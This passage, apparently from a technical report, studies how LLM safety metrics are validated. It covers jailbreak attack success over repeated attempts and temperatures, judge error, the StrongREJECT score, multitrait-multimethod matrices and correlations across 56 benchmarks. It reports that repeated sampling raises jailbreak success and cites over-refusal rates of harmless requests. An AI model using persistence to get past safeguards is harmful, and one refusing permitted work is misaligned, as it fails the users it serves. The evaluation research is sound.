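|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Model B | 10% | 65% | 99% |

Model B is safer against someone who asks once but far less safe against someone who persists. Both rates are correct, but they measure different things, so a metric based on one attempt could correlate poorly with a metric based on ten even if both judges were perfect.

Published comparisons have mixed success rates from a single attempt with rates from many attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper by Huang and colleagues that reported a success rate of 0.89 for a new attack and 0.31 for an older one. The new attack was scored on the highest-scoring of 392 responses to each request, and the older attack on a single response. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

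They then repeated part of the experiment at different temperatures, which control how random a model's responses are. The success rate for one attempt stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the rate for the best of 49 attempts rose steadily. The added randomness gave more requests a small chance of success, making the model more like model B. In another test, they sent unmodified prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each and got a success rate of 0.83. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 0.88 on that model. The two studies used different judges, but a developer who allows 50 attempts needs a baseline that also allows 50.

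Even with matching definitions, poorly chosen prompts can distort the measurement. The same earlier study, by Chu and colleagues, used 160 supposedly harmful prompts, and between 31% and 52% of them were counted as successes without any jailbreak. One was a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts about political activities against the usage policy they were supposed to violate. They found that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, arguably in seven and not at all in two. A model that helpfully answers such prompts gets a worse safety score.

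The judge can spoil the measurement too. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is

$$E(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 0.50. On one model's responses, the judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, so the reported rate is 0.60. On the other's, the figures are 76% and 16%, and the reported rate is 0.46. The judge is 80% accurate on both models, yet one looks considerably safer. A developer therefore needs to check the judge's errors separately for each model. Overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

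### A score that combines refusal and quality

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, set out to stop evaluators from counting incompetent attempts as successes. Their StrongREJECT judge is a language model that records whether a response is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

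$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

A refusal scores 0 regardless of its other ratings. A non-refusal rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores $(0.75 + 0.50)/2$, or about 0.63.

To validate the score, Souly and colleagues had five people grade 1,361 responses that four models gave to 60 forbidden prompts under 17 jailbreak methods. The graders rated how much each response would help a malicious user, and the median grade was treated as the truth. The last column of the table below shows how well each judge reproduced the human ranking of jailbreak methods on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

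| Judge | Average overestimate (0 to 1 scale) | Average absolute error | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| String match | 0.484 | 0.580 | −0.39 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, written instructions | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, small trained model | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.90 |

This is good evidence that StrongREJECT measured how useful those responses were to an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the evidence does not necessarily apply when an evaluator uses a different model as the judge.

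The lowest grade on the human scale was for an answer that "either refuses or fails to assist", so the labels cannot show whether the judge can tell refusing from failing to assist. The judge is instructed to count any response with no specific, helpful information as a refusal, which puts harmless partial answers and empty agreement in the same category as "I can't help with that". Anyone who reported the "refused" variable as a refusal rate would therefore overstate how often models decline.

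The multiplication also guarantees a relation between refusal and harmfulness. If $R$ is the share of responses that the judge labels refusals and $Q$ is the average quality of the rest, a model's mean score is $H = (1-R)\,Q$. In this invented example, quality has no correlation at all with the refusal rate:

| Model | Refusal rate $R$ | Quality of non-refusals $Q$ | Harmfulness $H$ | Harmlessness $1-H$ |
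|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Refusal nevertheless correlates 0.88 with harmlessness. If all four models had the same quality, the correlation would be 1. Neither figure is convergent evidence, because both are consequences of the formula.

The formula suits its original purpose because a refusal and a useless answer are equally worthless to an attacker. But it can't be used to test whether refusal and harmfulness are distinct. The two may also overlap more as models improve. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks tended to make answers worse, but *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average performance loss falls from 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for the stronger Opus 4.6. If useless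 answers become rare, refusal will account for most of the remaining differences in harmfulness.

*AgentHarm* (2024) reports refusal and harm separately. One judge grades how much of a harmful task an AI agent completed, and another checks whether the agent refused at any point. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an agent may refuse after it has already taken some steps, so a refusal does not by definition mean that no harm was done. In practice, refusals and very low harm scores still tend to go together. Under one jailbreak, GPT-4o refused 13.6% of tasks and had an average harm score of 84.2% on the rest. Its overall harm score was 72.7%, which the tasks it did not refuse account for on their own (0.864 × 0.842), so the refused tasks must have added almost nothing.

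### Scoring only the responses that are not refusals

One way to separate the constructs is to calculate harmfulness from the non-refusals alone, which gives $Q$ instead of $H$. This works well when refusals are rare. Under the same jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it did not refuse and 82% on harmless versions of the tasks, so AgentHarm could reasonably conclude that the jailbreak had not made the model less capable.

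The comparison becomes misleading when models refuse different requests. Suppose 60 of 100 harmful requests are minor, and answers to them score 0.2 for harmfulness. The other 40 are serious, and answers to them score 0.8. A model that answers everything averages 0.44. After further training, it refuses 50 of the minor requests, perhaps because their wording is blunter, and answers the rest as before. Its average over all 100 requests falls to 0.34, but its average among non-refusals rises to 0.68. The second average makes the model's answers look more harmful, although the model has become safer and the answers it still gives have not changed.

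Medical statisticians call this problem truncation by death. If a trial measures quality of life and some patients die, those patients have no quality of life to record. Wang, Zhou and Richardson warn in *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2016) that comparing only the survivors may produce selection bias. *Causal Inference* (2017) describes one solution, which is to estimate the treatment's effect on people who would survive with or without it. Doctors cannot identify these people directly, because each patient either receives the treatment or doesn't.

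AI evaluators have an advantage here because they can send the same requests to both models and compare harmfulness on those that both answer. In the example, there are 50 such requests, and their average harmfulness score is 0.68 both before and after training, which correctly shows no change. Evaluators should send each request more than once, because a model may refuse it one time and answer it the next. They should also report refusal rates alongside the result, since it applies only to requests that both models answer.

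*Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this selection can hide in tests for social bias, where researchers often discard refusals before scoring. Llama 3.1, the only one of three small models to refuse any prompts, refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans in one dataset and 20 of 60 otherwise similar prompts about Americans. Discarding the refusals removed this difference from the data. Including them did not help, because most of the bias metrics treated a polite refusal as unbiased. On one metric, the ratio of North Korean to American bias scores fell from 2.16 to 1.95, so the relative bias against North Koreans appeared smaller even though the model refused prompts about them more often.

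In a second dataset, the original search pattern did not match 20 of the refusals because they contained a curly apostrophe. Leaving them out would have cut the ratio of refusal rates from 1.76 to 1.15. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the scores of completed answers, with a separate category for responses that begin with a disclaimer and then answer.

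### Relations to predict in advance

Once the constructs are defined, a developer can write down the expected correlations before collecting any scores. The table below measures jailbreak resistance as 100% minus the attack success rate and harmlessness as 1 minus mean harmfulness, so higher means safer for both. Over-refusal has no obviously safer direction, so the table uses the share of harmless requests that a model accepts.

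Two of the predictions are less certain than the others. Models that refuse more direct harmful requests should also resist jailbreaks better, but the correlation may be weak. In AgentHarm's tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% of direct requests and GPT-4o refused 48.9%, but under the jailbreak they refused only 16.7% and 13.6%. The relation between refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones depends on whether models recognise harm or merely react to alarming words. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, Airavata-7B had a much higher over-refusal rate than Baichuan2-7B on one benchmark (40.7% against 5.6%), but its rate of harmful compliance was only slightly lower (11.7% against 13.5%).

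| Pair of scores | Predicted correlation | True by definition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal as labelled by people, and by a language model | Strongly positive | No | Both measure the same construct |
| Refusal of direct requests, and jailbreak resistance | Positive | No | Safety training should raise both, but jailbreaks can remove the difference between models |
| Jailbreak resistance over one attempt, and over ten | Positive, possibly weak | No | The result depends on how chances of success are spread over requests |
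| Refusal, and harmlessness of all responses from a separate judge | Positive | Partly | A real refusal gives no help, but harmless partial answers weaken the relation |
| Refusal, and harmlessness from StrongREJECT, same responses | Strongly positive | Largely | The formula sets every refusal to zero |
| Refusal, and jailbreak resistance from a judge that checks only for refusal, same responses and same judge | Exactly 1 | Yes | These are two names for one measurement |
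| Refusal, and harmlessness of non-refusals only | Weak | No | Willingness and quality are different constructs, though selection can make the correlation negative |
| Refusal of harmful requests, and acceptance of harmless ones | Negative if models react to wording, weak if they recognise harm | No | Alarming words appear in both kinds of request |

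## How the multitrait-multimethod matrix works

Predictions like these are about traits, but a developer can only correlate scores. Two scores may correlate highly because the traits are related or because the same judge produced both. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed separating these explanations by measuring several traits with several methods and comparing the correlations.

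Campbell and Fiske describe every test as a "trait-method unit", a combination of a trait and a procedure that could also measure something else. Both affect the scores. In 1920 the psychologist E. L. Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voice quality correlated at 0.63. He blamed a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every rating. But his only evidence was that 0.63 seemed unreasonably high, and Campbell and Fiske argue that a clear demonstration needs more than one trait and more than one method.

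One example comes from a study that measured attitudes toward fathers, bosses and peers with both an interview and a checklist of descriptive traits. In the interviews, attitudes toward father and boss correlated 0.64, but most of that correlation apparently came from the interview method rather than a general attitude toward authority. When one of the two attitudes was measured by interview and the other by checklist, the correlations were only 0.08 and 0.19. Attitudes toward the boss measured by interview correlated −0.10 with the same attitudes measured by checklist.

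### Nine scores and 36 correlations

For safety scores, the three traits could be jailbreak resistance, refusal of direct harmful requests, and harmlessness of answers. The three methods could be a trained classifier, a language-model judge with a written rubric, and human raters. Each model in the panel then has nine scores, which gives 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 correlations of three kinds:

| Kind of correlation | Example | Number | Technical name |
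|---|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different method | Refusal by classifier, and refusal by people | 9 | Monotrait-heteromethod |
| Same method, different trait | Refusal by classifier, and jailbreak resistance by classifier | 9 | Heterotrait-monomethod |
| Different trait and different method | Refusal by classifier, and jailbreak resistance by people | 18 | Heterotrait-heteromethod |

This report calls these correlations "same-trait", "same-method" and "unmatched". The evaluator should use a different set of requests for each trait and avoid a formula like StrongREJECT's, which sets the harmfulness of every refusal to zero. Otherwise some of the correlations will be high by definition.

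The diagonal of the matrix holds the nine reliabilities. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between "maximally similar" methods of measuring a trait, and validity is agreement between "maximally different" ones. Two language models that apply the same rubric are fairly close to the reliability end, so an evaluator who counts them as two methods will probably overestimate convergence.

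### What the correlations should look like

Write $T_1$ for the score that method 1 gives for trait $T$, and let $U$ and $V$ be other traits. Campbell and Fiske make four comparisons:

- **Convergence.** Same-trait correlations should be significantly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing: $r(T_1,T_2) > 0$.
- **Against unmatched correlations.** A score should correlate more with another measure of its own trait than with a different trait measured by a different method: $r(T_1,T_2) > r(T_1,U_2)$ and $r(T_1,T_2) > r(U_1,T_2)$.
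- **Against same-method correlations.** It should also correlate more with another measure of its own trait than with a different trait measured by the same method: $r(T_1,T_2) > r(T_1,U_1)$ and $r(T_1,T_2) > r(T_2,U_2)$.
- **Pattern.** The traits should relate to one another in the same way whatever the method. If $r(T_1,U_1) > r(T_1,V_1)$, then $r(T_i,U_j) > r(T_i,V_j)$ should hold for any methods $i$ and $j$.

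Meeting the convergence criterion is evidence of convergent validity, and meeting the other three is evidence of discriminant validity. In the safety example, each same-trait correlation is compared with eight others: four between different traits measured by different methods, and four between different traits measured by the same method. The pattern comparison would fail if refusal correlated more strongly with harmlessness than with jailbreak resistance in the classifier's scores, but less strongly in people's ratings.

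A refusal score should correlate more with another refusal score than with a jailbreak score from an unrelated method. Campbell and Fiske wrote that this criterion may seem too obvious to mention, but that published tests often failed it. The refusal score should also correlate more with the other refusal score than with a jailbreak score from the same method, which is harder to achieve. In the matrix that Campbell and Fiske invented as an illustration, only one of the three methods meets this second criterion, and only "to some degree". They thought this was typical of research on individual differences.

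The real matrices they collected were worse. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and also took a word-association test of the same traits. The peer ratings of different traits correlated 0.63 to 0.78 with one another, close to their reliabilities of 0.74 to 0.89. Peer ratings and test scores for the same trait correlated 0.10 to 0.16. Popular children may have received high marks for everything.

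The problem also appears in studies with no human raters, so halo effects are not the only possible cause. When a researcher measured hunger and thirst in laboratory animals with an activity wheel, the two measurements correlated at 0.87, about as highly as each correlated with a repeat of itself. Hunger measured with the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured with an obstruction box.

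The researcher's purpose determines which variables count as traits and which as methods. Campbell and Fiske illustrated this by rearranging R. L. Thorndike's 1936 data on social intelligence. Three subtests of social intelligence (memory, comprehension and vocabulary) correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another. They correlated 0.29 to 0.48 with subtests of mental alertness, so the data did not support social intelligence as a separate trait. When Campbell and Fiske instead treated memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits, comprehension and vocabulary showed some validity. Similarly, a safety researcher might treat fraud requests and weapons requests as two methods of measuring refusal, then find that willingness to help with each is a separate trait.

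### Metrics A and B in the matrix

The two invented metrics from the discussion of shared judges show how the comparisons work. Metric A has a trait share of 0.60 and a method share of 0.15, while metric B has 0.25 and 0.55. Suppose that all nine scores have A's shares, that the three methods are unrelated, and that each pair of traits correlates 0.4. Under the trait-method-error equation, the three kinds of correlation are

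$$r_\text{same trait} = t \qquad r_\text{same method} = 0.4\,t + m \qquad r_\text{unmatched} = 0.4\,t$$

In the full matrix for A below, J is jailbreak resistance, R is refusal and H is harmlessness. Method 1 is the classifier, method 2 is the language model and method 3 is people. Reliabilities are in brackets and same-trait correlations are in bold.

| | J1 | R1 | H1 | J2 | R2 | H2 | J3 | R3 | H3 |
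|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | (0.75) | | | | | | | | |
| R1 | 0.39 | (0.75) | | | | | | | |
| H1 | 0.39 | 0.39 | (0.75) | | | | | | |
| J2 | **0.60** | 0.24 | 0.24 | (0.75) | | | | | |
| R2 | 0.24 | **0.60** | 0.24 | 0.39 | (0.75) | | | | |
| H2 | 0.24 | 0.24 | **0.60** | 0.39 | 0.39 | (0.75) | | | |
| J3 | **0.60** | 0.24 | 0.24 | **0.60** | 0.24 | 0.24 | (0.75) | | |
| R3 | 0.24 | **0.60** | 0.24 | 0.24 | **0.60** | 0.24 | 0.39 | (0.75) | |
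| H3 | 0.24 | 0.24 | **0.60** | 0.24 | 0.24 | **0.60** | 0.39 | 0.39 | (0.75) |

Metric A passes because its same-trait correlations (0.60) are higher than both its same-method correlations (0.39) and its unmatched correlations (0.24). If the nine scores have B's shares instead, the same-trait correlations are 0.25, the same-method correlations 0.65 and the unmatched correlations 0.10. B's same-trait correlations are higher than its unmatched ones, so it measures the trait to some extent. But B fails the test because they are far lower than its same-method correlations. A refusal score from B's classifier correlates much more strongly with the same classifier's jailbreak score than with a refusal score from any other method. The pattern comparison does not distinguish the two metrics here, because all the traits are equally related.

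B looked better than A in the earlier comparison with an older metric that used the same judge (0.80 against 0.75), but A looks better in the matrix.

Real correlations are much noisier, especially when the panel is small. With 20 models, the 95% confidence interval is 0.21 to 0.82 for a correlation of 0.60, and −0.06 to 0.71 for a correlation of 0.39. With a panel of that size, metric A could easily fail some of its comparisons by chance.

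### A metric that passes because its methods share a fault

A hypothetical metric C has a trait share of only 0.25. Another 0.40 of its variance comes from an artifact that affects all three methods and all three traits. For example, the classifier, the language model and the human raters might all rate models with a courteous tone as safer. The share specific to each method is 0.05, and the remaining 0.30 is error. The artifact adds 0.40 to every correlation in the matrix.

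| | Trait share | Artifact share | Method share | Same-trait | Same-method | Unmatched | Correlation with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Metric B | 0.25 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Metric C | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

C passes every comparison that A passes and has the highest same-trait correlation of the three, at 0.65. But 0.40 of that correlation comes from courtesy, and C measures the trait no better than B does.

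Campbell and Fiske knew about this problem, and two of the methods in their invented matrix overlap. The unmatched correlations between those two methods are 0.32 to 0.43, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.2 for the other pairs of methods. They concluded that researchers can usually hope only for evidence of relative validity, which depends on how far the same-trait correlations rise above the unmatched ones. Subtracting the unmatched correlations from the same-trait ones removes an artifact that raises both equally. The difference is 0.36 for A but only 0.15 for both B and C. If the traits are not negatively correlated, this difference is also the smallest trait share that could have produced the matrix.

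This check would still miss an artifact that affects only one trait. If all three methods counted apologies as refusals, the error would raise the same-trait correlations for refusal and leave most correlations between different traits unchanged, making it indistinguishable from the trait in the matrix.

The high unmatched correlations are a warning sign for C, but they can also occur without an artifact. If the traits correlated 0.77 instead of 0.4, a good metric with a trait share of 0.65, a method share of 0.05 and no artifact would produce the same 36 correlations. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator needs either a reason from outside the matrix to think that the traits are less closely related than that, or a method that the artifact does not affect. Suppose she replaces the human raters with a method that has the same trait share but is unaffected by courtesy. Its same-trait correlations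 with the classifier and the language model will be 0.25, well below the 0.55 between different traits scored by either of those judges, so C will fail.

The methods must therefore be sensitive to different things. A classifier trained on human labels, a language model trained on human preferences and a group of human raters may all react to the same irrelevant features, even though they seem like three different methods.

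### Factor models of trait and method

Comparing the correlations by eye has other limits. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that random error distorts the raw correlations used in the original guidelines, and that the guidelines include no formal significance tests for the comparisons. For example, noisy human ratings lower the same-trait correlations with a classifier but not the correlations among the classifier's own scores, so a good measure of refusal may fail only because the ratings are noisy.

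Confirmatory factor analysis deals with random error by estimating the parts of each score. The researcher specifies in advance that each score depends on one trait factor and one method factor:

$$x_{Tm} = \lambda_{Tm}\,T + \mu_{Tm}\,M_m + e_{Tm}$$

Here $x_{Tm}$ is the score for trait $T$ by method $m$, rescaled to have variance 1. $T$ and $M_m$ are latent factors, also with variance 1, and $e_{Tm}$ is error. If trait and method factors are uncorrelated, the squared loadings $\lambda_{Tm}^2$ and $\mu_{Tm}^2$ are the trait and method shares of the score's variance. Software searches for the loadings and factor correlations that best reproduce the observed matrix.

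Unlike inspection of the matrix, the model can estimate separate shares of trait, method and error variance for each score. The classifier might measure refusal well but harmlessness badly, which an average over the matrix would hide. The model also estimates how strongly the traits correlate after accounting for method and error. Researchers can test specific claims too. For instance, they can remove the method factors to see whether the fit gets worse, or fix the correlation between refusal and jailbreak resistance at 1 to see whether a single trait is enough to explain both.

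Three traits and three methods give 36 correlations, from which the full model estimates 24 quantities: 18 loadings, three correlations between traits and three between methods. With only two methods, the model would have to estimate 16 quantities from 15 correlations, so it would have no unique solution.

Even with enough correlations, the model often fails. Marsh and colleagues call it the conceptual "gold standard" but not an empirical one. The software may not converge on a solution, or it may produce a negative error variance or a set of correlations that cannot occur together. This happens even with data simulated to fit the model.

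Metric C shows one reason. In a factor model, an artifact common to all methods appears as a correlation between the method factors. If all nine scores have the same shares, there are only three different correlations to explain (0.65, 0.55 and 0.50) and four unknowns. Each row in this table reproduces all three correlations exactly:

| Trait share | Correlation between traits | Method share | Correlation between methods | Implied correlation of score with trait |
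|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.81 |

Statisticians call such a model unidentified, because even unlimited data could not determine its values. Real scores never have exactly equal shares, so one solution will usually fit slightly better than the rest. But if the shares are similar, many solutions fit almost equally well, and chance differences in the data determine which fits best or push an estimate outside the possible range.

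Researchers often respond by simplifying the model. They may force the method factors to be uncorrelated, drop one method factor, or replace the method factors with correlations between the errors of scores from the same method. Marsh and colleagues say that these versions are more stable but restrict how the model can represent method effects, and that experts do not agree on which is best. The choice can greatly change the result. For metric C, a model with uncorrelated method factors would converge without trouble but give the result most favorable to the metric, shown in the last row of the table, where the whole artifact is attributed to the trait.

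Marsh and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps the original comparisons. The researcher takes several measurements for each combination of trait and method, uses them to estimate correlations free of random error, and then tests the comparisons statistically. They demonstrate this with data from 18,047 students, measuring five constructs, such as interest and self-concept, in each of five school subjects. An AI evaluator could easily get several measurements by splitting each set of prompts into three, but could not assemble thousands of independently developed models. Correcting for random error would also not remove metric C's artifact, because courtesy is not a source of random error.

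### Matrices for language models

Researchers have applied part of the design to 56 benchmarks, grouped by concept and scoring format. Most of the fuller attempts for language models concern personality, and some work that uses the multitrait-multimethod name doesn't produce a matrix of correlations. For example, *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) arranges existing metrics in a grid whose rows are traits, such as a model's alignment with a reference position, and whose columns are ways of changing the prompt, such as paraphrasing it, translating it or assigning the model a persona.

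The grid is a useful list of methods to vary. If a model's answers change when an evaluator translates the prompt but not when she paraphrases it, the cause is probably the language rather than general instability. But the cells contain metric names, not correlations, and Sakhawat and colleagues leave the empirical work to future studies. Some of their nine metrics would also need new formulas before those studies. They present a linguistic divergence score and a paraphrase instability score as measures of the same trait, yet they calculate the first by dividing by the second. A model that is very unstable under paraphrase would therefore tend to get a lower divergence score.

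Three other studies did collect scores. They differ in how similar their methods are and in what they correlate, so their figures are not directly comparable.

| | Scores correlated across | Traits | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality tests (2023) | 1,250 simulated profiles per model | Big Five personality traits | Two questionnaires |
| Persona consistency (2026) | 75 to 100 personas | Six personality facets | Self-report, scenario choices, open-ended answers |
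| Self-report and behaviour (2026) | 25 models | Five traits of AI behaviour | Self-report, human ratings, language-model judges |

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave 18 models two questionnaires, of 300 and 44 items, that measure the Big Five personality traits. They varied the biography and instructions in the prompt to simulate different profiles. The evidence of validity was stronger for larger models and for models trained to follow instructions. Contreras (2026), reviewing this work in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, puts the convergent correlations at about 0.80 to 0.90 for the largest instruction-trained models.

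But both methods are questionnaires, so these correlations are closer to the reliability end of Campbell and Fiske's continuum. Serapio-García and colleagues also required only that convergent correlations be at least 0.40 higher, on average, than the unmatched ones. A test of unrelated traits with a trait share of 0.45 and a method share of 0.50 would meet that requirement, even though the method affects its scores more than the trait does. Metric A, with a difference of 0.36, would not meet it because its traits are related.

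Research on user simulators, which are language models instructed to act as a particular person, applies the matrix more fully. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, measured six facets of personality, including assertiveness and respectfulness. Each simulated person filled in a questionnaire, chose what to do in everyday scenarios, and answered open-ended questions. A fixed key scored the scenario choices, and a language model judged the open-ended answers.

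For 75 well-known people and fictional characters, Zhang and colleagues combined five ways of describing a persona with four models. This gave 20 matrices and 360 tests, one for each facet and pair of methods in each matrix:

| Comparison | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Same-trait correlation significantly above zero | 99% |
| Higher than the unmatched correlations | 79% |
| Higher than the same-method correlations | 71% |
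| All three | 68% |

The average convergent correlation was 0.73, so an evaluator who checked only convergence would have found almost nothing wrong. The failures were concentrated in particular facets. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test, but for creative imagination the convergent correlation exceeded the same-method correlations in only 18% of tests. On personas drawn from two collections of real chatbot conversations, 75% and 63% of tests passed all three comparisons.

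The same model produces the questionnaire answers, the scenario choices and the open-ended text, so Zhang and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out a bias shared across all three methods. They also compared the scores with votes on a public website about the personalities of the same people and characters. The average correlation with these votes was 0.62 for the questionnaire, 0.57 for the scenarios and 0.52 for the open-ended answers. The drop from 0.73 may come from the shared model or from the votes, which are noisy and cover broad traits instead of specific facets, but Zhang and colleagues could not separate these two explanations.

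Contreras compared methods that differ much more, self-reports and ratings of responses. He wrote 300 self-report items about typical AI behaviour and gave each one to 25 models 30 times. The answers formed five highly reliable scales: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. He then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary user prompts. Three language-model judges rated the responses on the same five traits, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

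The paper uses the term "multitrait-multimethod matrix" for a comparison of the five scales with the Big Five. The largest of those 25 correlations was 0.53, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Because the two questionnaires measure different traits, that table has no true same-trait correlations. The ratings of behaviour are closer to what Campbell and Fiske had in mind. Averaged over the five traits, the same-trait correlations were:

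- 0.51 between human raters and language-model judges
- 0.13 between self-report and language-model judges
- 0.09 between self-report and human raters

Unreliable human ratings do not explain the last figure, since Contreras estimated that the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. Self-report also depended on question format. Direct statements and scenario items about the same tendencies ranked the models in unrelated orders (average correlation −0.07).

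The results for responsiveness depend on which method the evaluator adds to self-report. Models' self-ratings of responsiveness correlated 0.43 with their self-ratings of deference. They correlated 0.53 with ratings of responsiveness from language-model judges, but only 0.18 with human ratings. The correlation between methods therefore exceeds the correlation between the two self-reported traits only when the second method is a language model. Language models may share an idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, though with 25 models the evidence for this is only suggestive.

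Guardedness is the trait closest to refusal, although the prompts invited caution more than outright refusal. Human raters and judges agreed more on guardedness than on any other trait (0.63), but the correlation between self-report and human ratings was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while human raters placed it almost two standard deviations above average.

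## A test of 56 benchmarks by concept and by scoring format

Many safety benchmarks already exist, so researchers can look for trait and method effects without writing a new test. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks and compared the rankings. Safety benchmarks that supposedly measure the same concept often ranked the models differently. Benchmarks with the same scoring format sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same concept.

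### Models, benchmarks and labels

The 53 models belong to 31 families, such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2, and the open ones have between 0.5 billion and 685 billion parameters. Desai and colleagues started from two large collections of benchmarks, SafetyPrompts and HELM. They left out benchmarks that need human scoring or several turns of conversation, and ran at most 1,000 items from each remaining benchmark.

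Testing convergence required several benchmarks for each concept, but developers describe what their benchmarks measure in inconsistent terms. The researchers therefore took a short phrase from each benchmark's paper and grouped the benchmarks whose phrases meant roughly the same thing. For example, one part of SG-Bench tests "safety discrimination capabilities" and Aegis is a "content safety" dataset, so the researchers labeled both "safety detection". For benchmarks in HELM, they used HELM's own categories where these existed.

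They then removed eight benchmarks. On four, the best model beat the median model by less than 5% of the possible score range. The other four ranked three models differently from HELM's published results, because models had often failed to answer in a form the scorer could match. One of these, bAbI, required one-word answers in its instructions, but the correct answer to 52 of its 1,000 items was a two-step route. Forty-seven models scored zero on those 52 items.

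The remaining 48 benchmarks have these labels:

| Label | Benchmarks | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 8 | Solve a school maths problem |
| Knowledge | 5 | Answer a medical exam question |
| Comprehension | 2 | Answer questions about a story |
| Summarization | 2 | Summarise a news article |
| Refusal | 10 | Respond to a harmful request |
| Bias | 8 | Answer a question that invites a stereotype |
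| Over-refusal | 3 | Respond to a harmless request that looks harmful |
| Safety detection | 3 | Label a text as safe or unsafe |
| Unsafe behaviour | 3 | Answer questions that test dangerous knowledge |
| Ethics | 2 | Judge whether an action is wrong |
| Privacy | 2 | Supply someone's email address |

The 56 benchmarks do not pair every concept with every scoring format, as a fully crossed design would. Each developer chose a format to suit one benchmark, so concept and format overlap. Language-model judges score nine of the ten refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning ones. If the refusal benchmarks agree with one another, the cause could be that they all measure refusal or the way the judges score it.

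Few, if any, benchmarks have enough evidence of validity to serve as a standard for the others. Desai and colleagues therefore compared groups of benchmarks and called the results "convergence" and "discrimination" instead of convergent and discriminant validity.

### Rank correlations within and between labels

For every pair of benchmarks, the researchers calculated the Spearman correlation between the benchmarks' rankings of the models. They averaged these correlations separately for pairs with the same label and pairs with different labels. The same-label average measures convergence, and the difference between it and the different-label average measures discrimination. Because models from the same family tend to score alike, the researchers resampled whole families to compute the confidence intervals.

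Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed consistently, and their average correlation was 0.29 higher than that of safety benchmarks with the same label. Within the refusal, safety detection and bias categories, correlations varied widely and were often near zero or negative. A company that used one refusal benchmark to pick the safer of two models might therefore have picked the other model if it had used a different refusal benchmark.

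The capability labels showed convergent but not discriminant validity. Apart from summarization, capability benchmarks with different labels correlated as strongly as those with the same label, with an average difference of 0.00. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks of other safety concepts. But the average difference in absolute correlation was only 0.04, which is weak evidence that these safety benchmarks measure capability.

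Refusal and over-refusal scores had an average correlation of −0.42, with both scored so that higher is better. Models that declined more harmful requests tended to accept fewer harmless ones, as one would expect if they react partly to alarming words. The correlation does not show whether refusal and over-refusal are two traits or opposite ends of one.

### One shared latent trait or two separate ones

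A ranking based on total scores ignores which items each model passed. For the 37 benchmarks that mark each item as a pass or a fail, Desai and colleagues used the simplest model in item response theory. It gives the probability that model $m$ passes item $i$ as

$$P(Y_{mi}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m-b_i)}}$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's latent trait and $b_i$ is the item's difficulty. A model whose trait equals the difficulty passes half the time, and one whose trait is a point higher passes 73% of the time.

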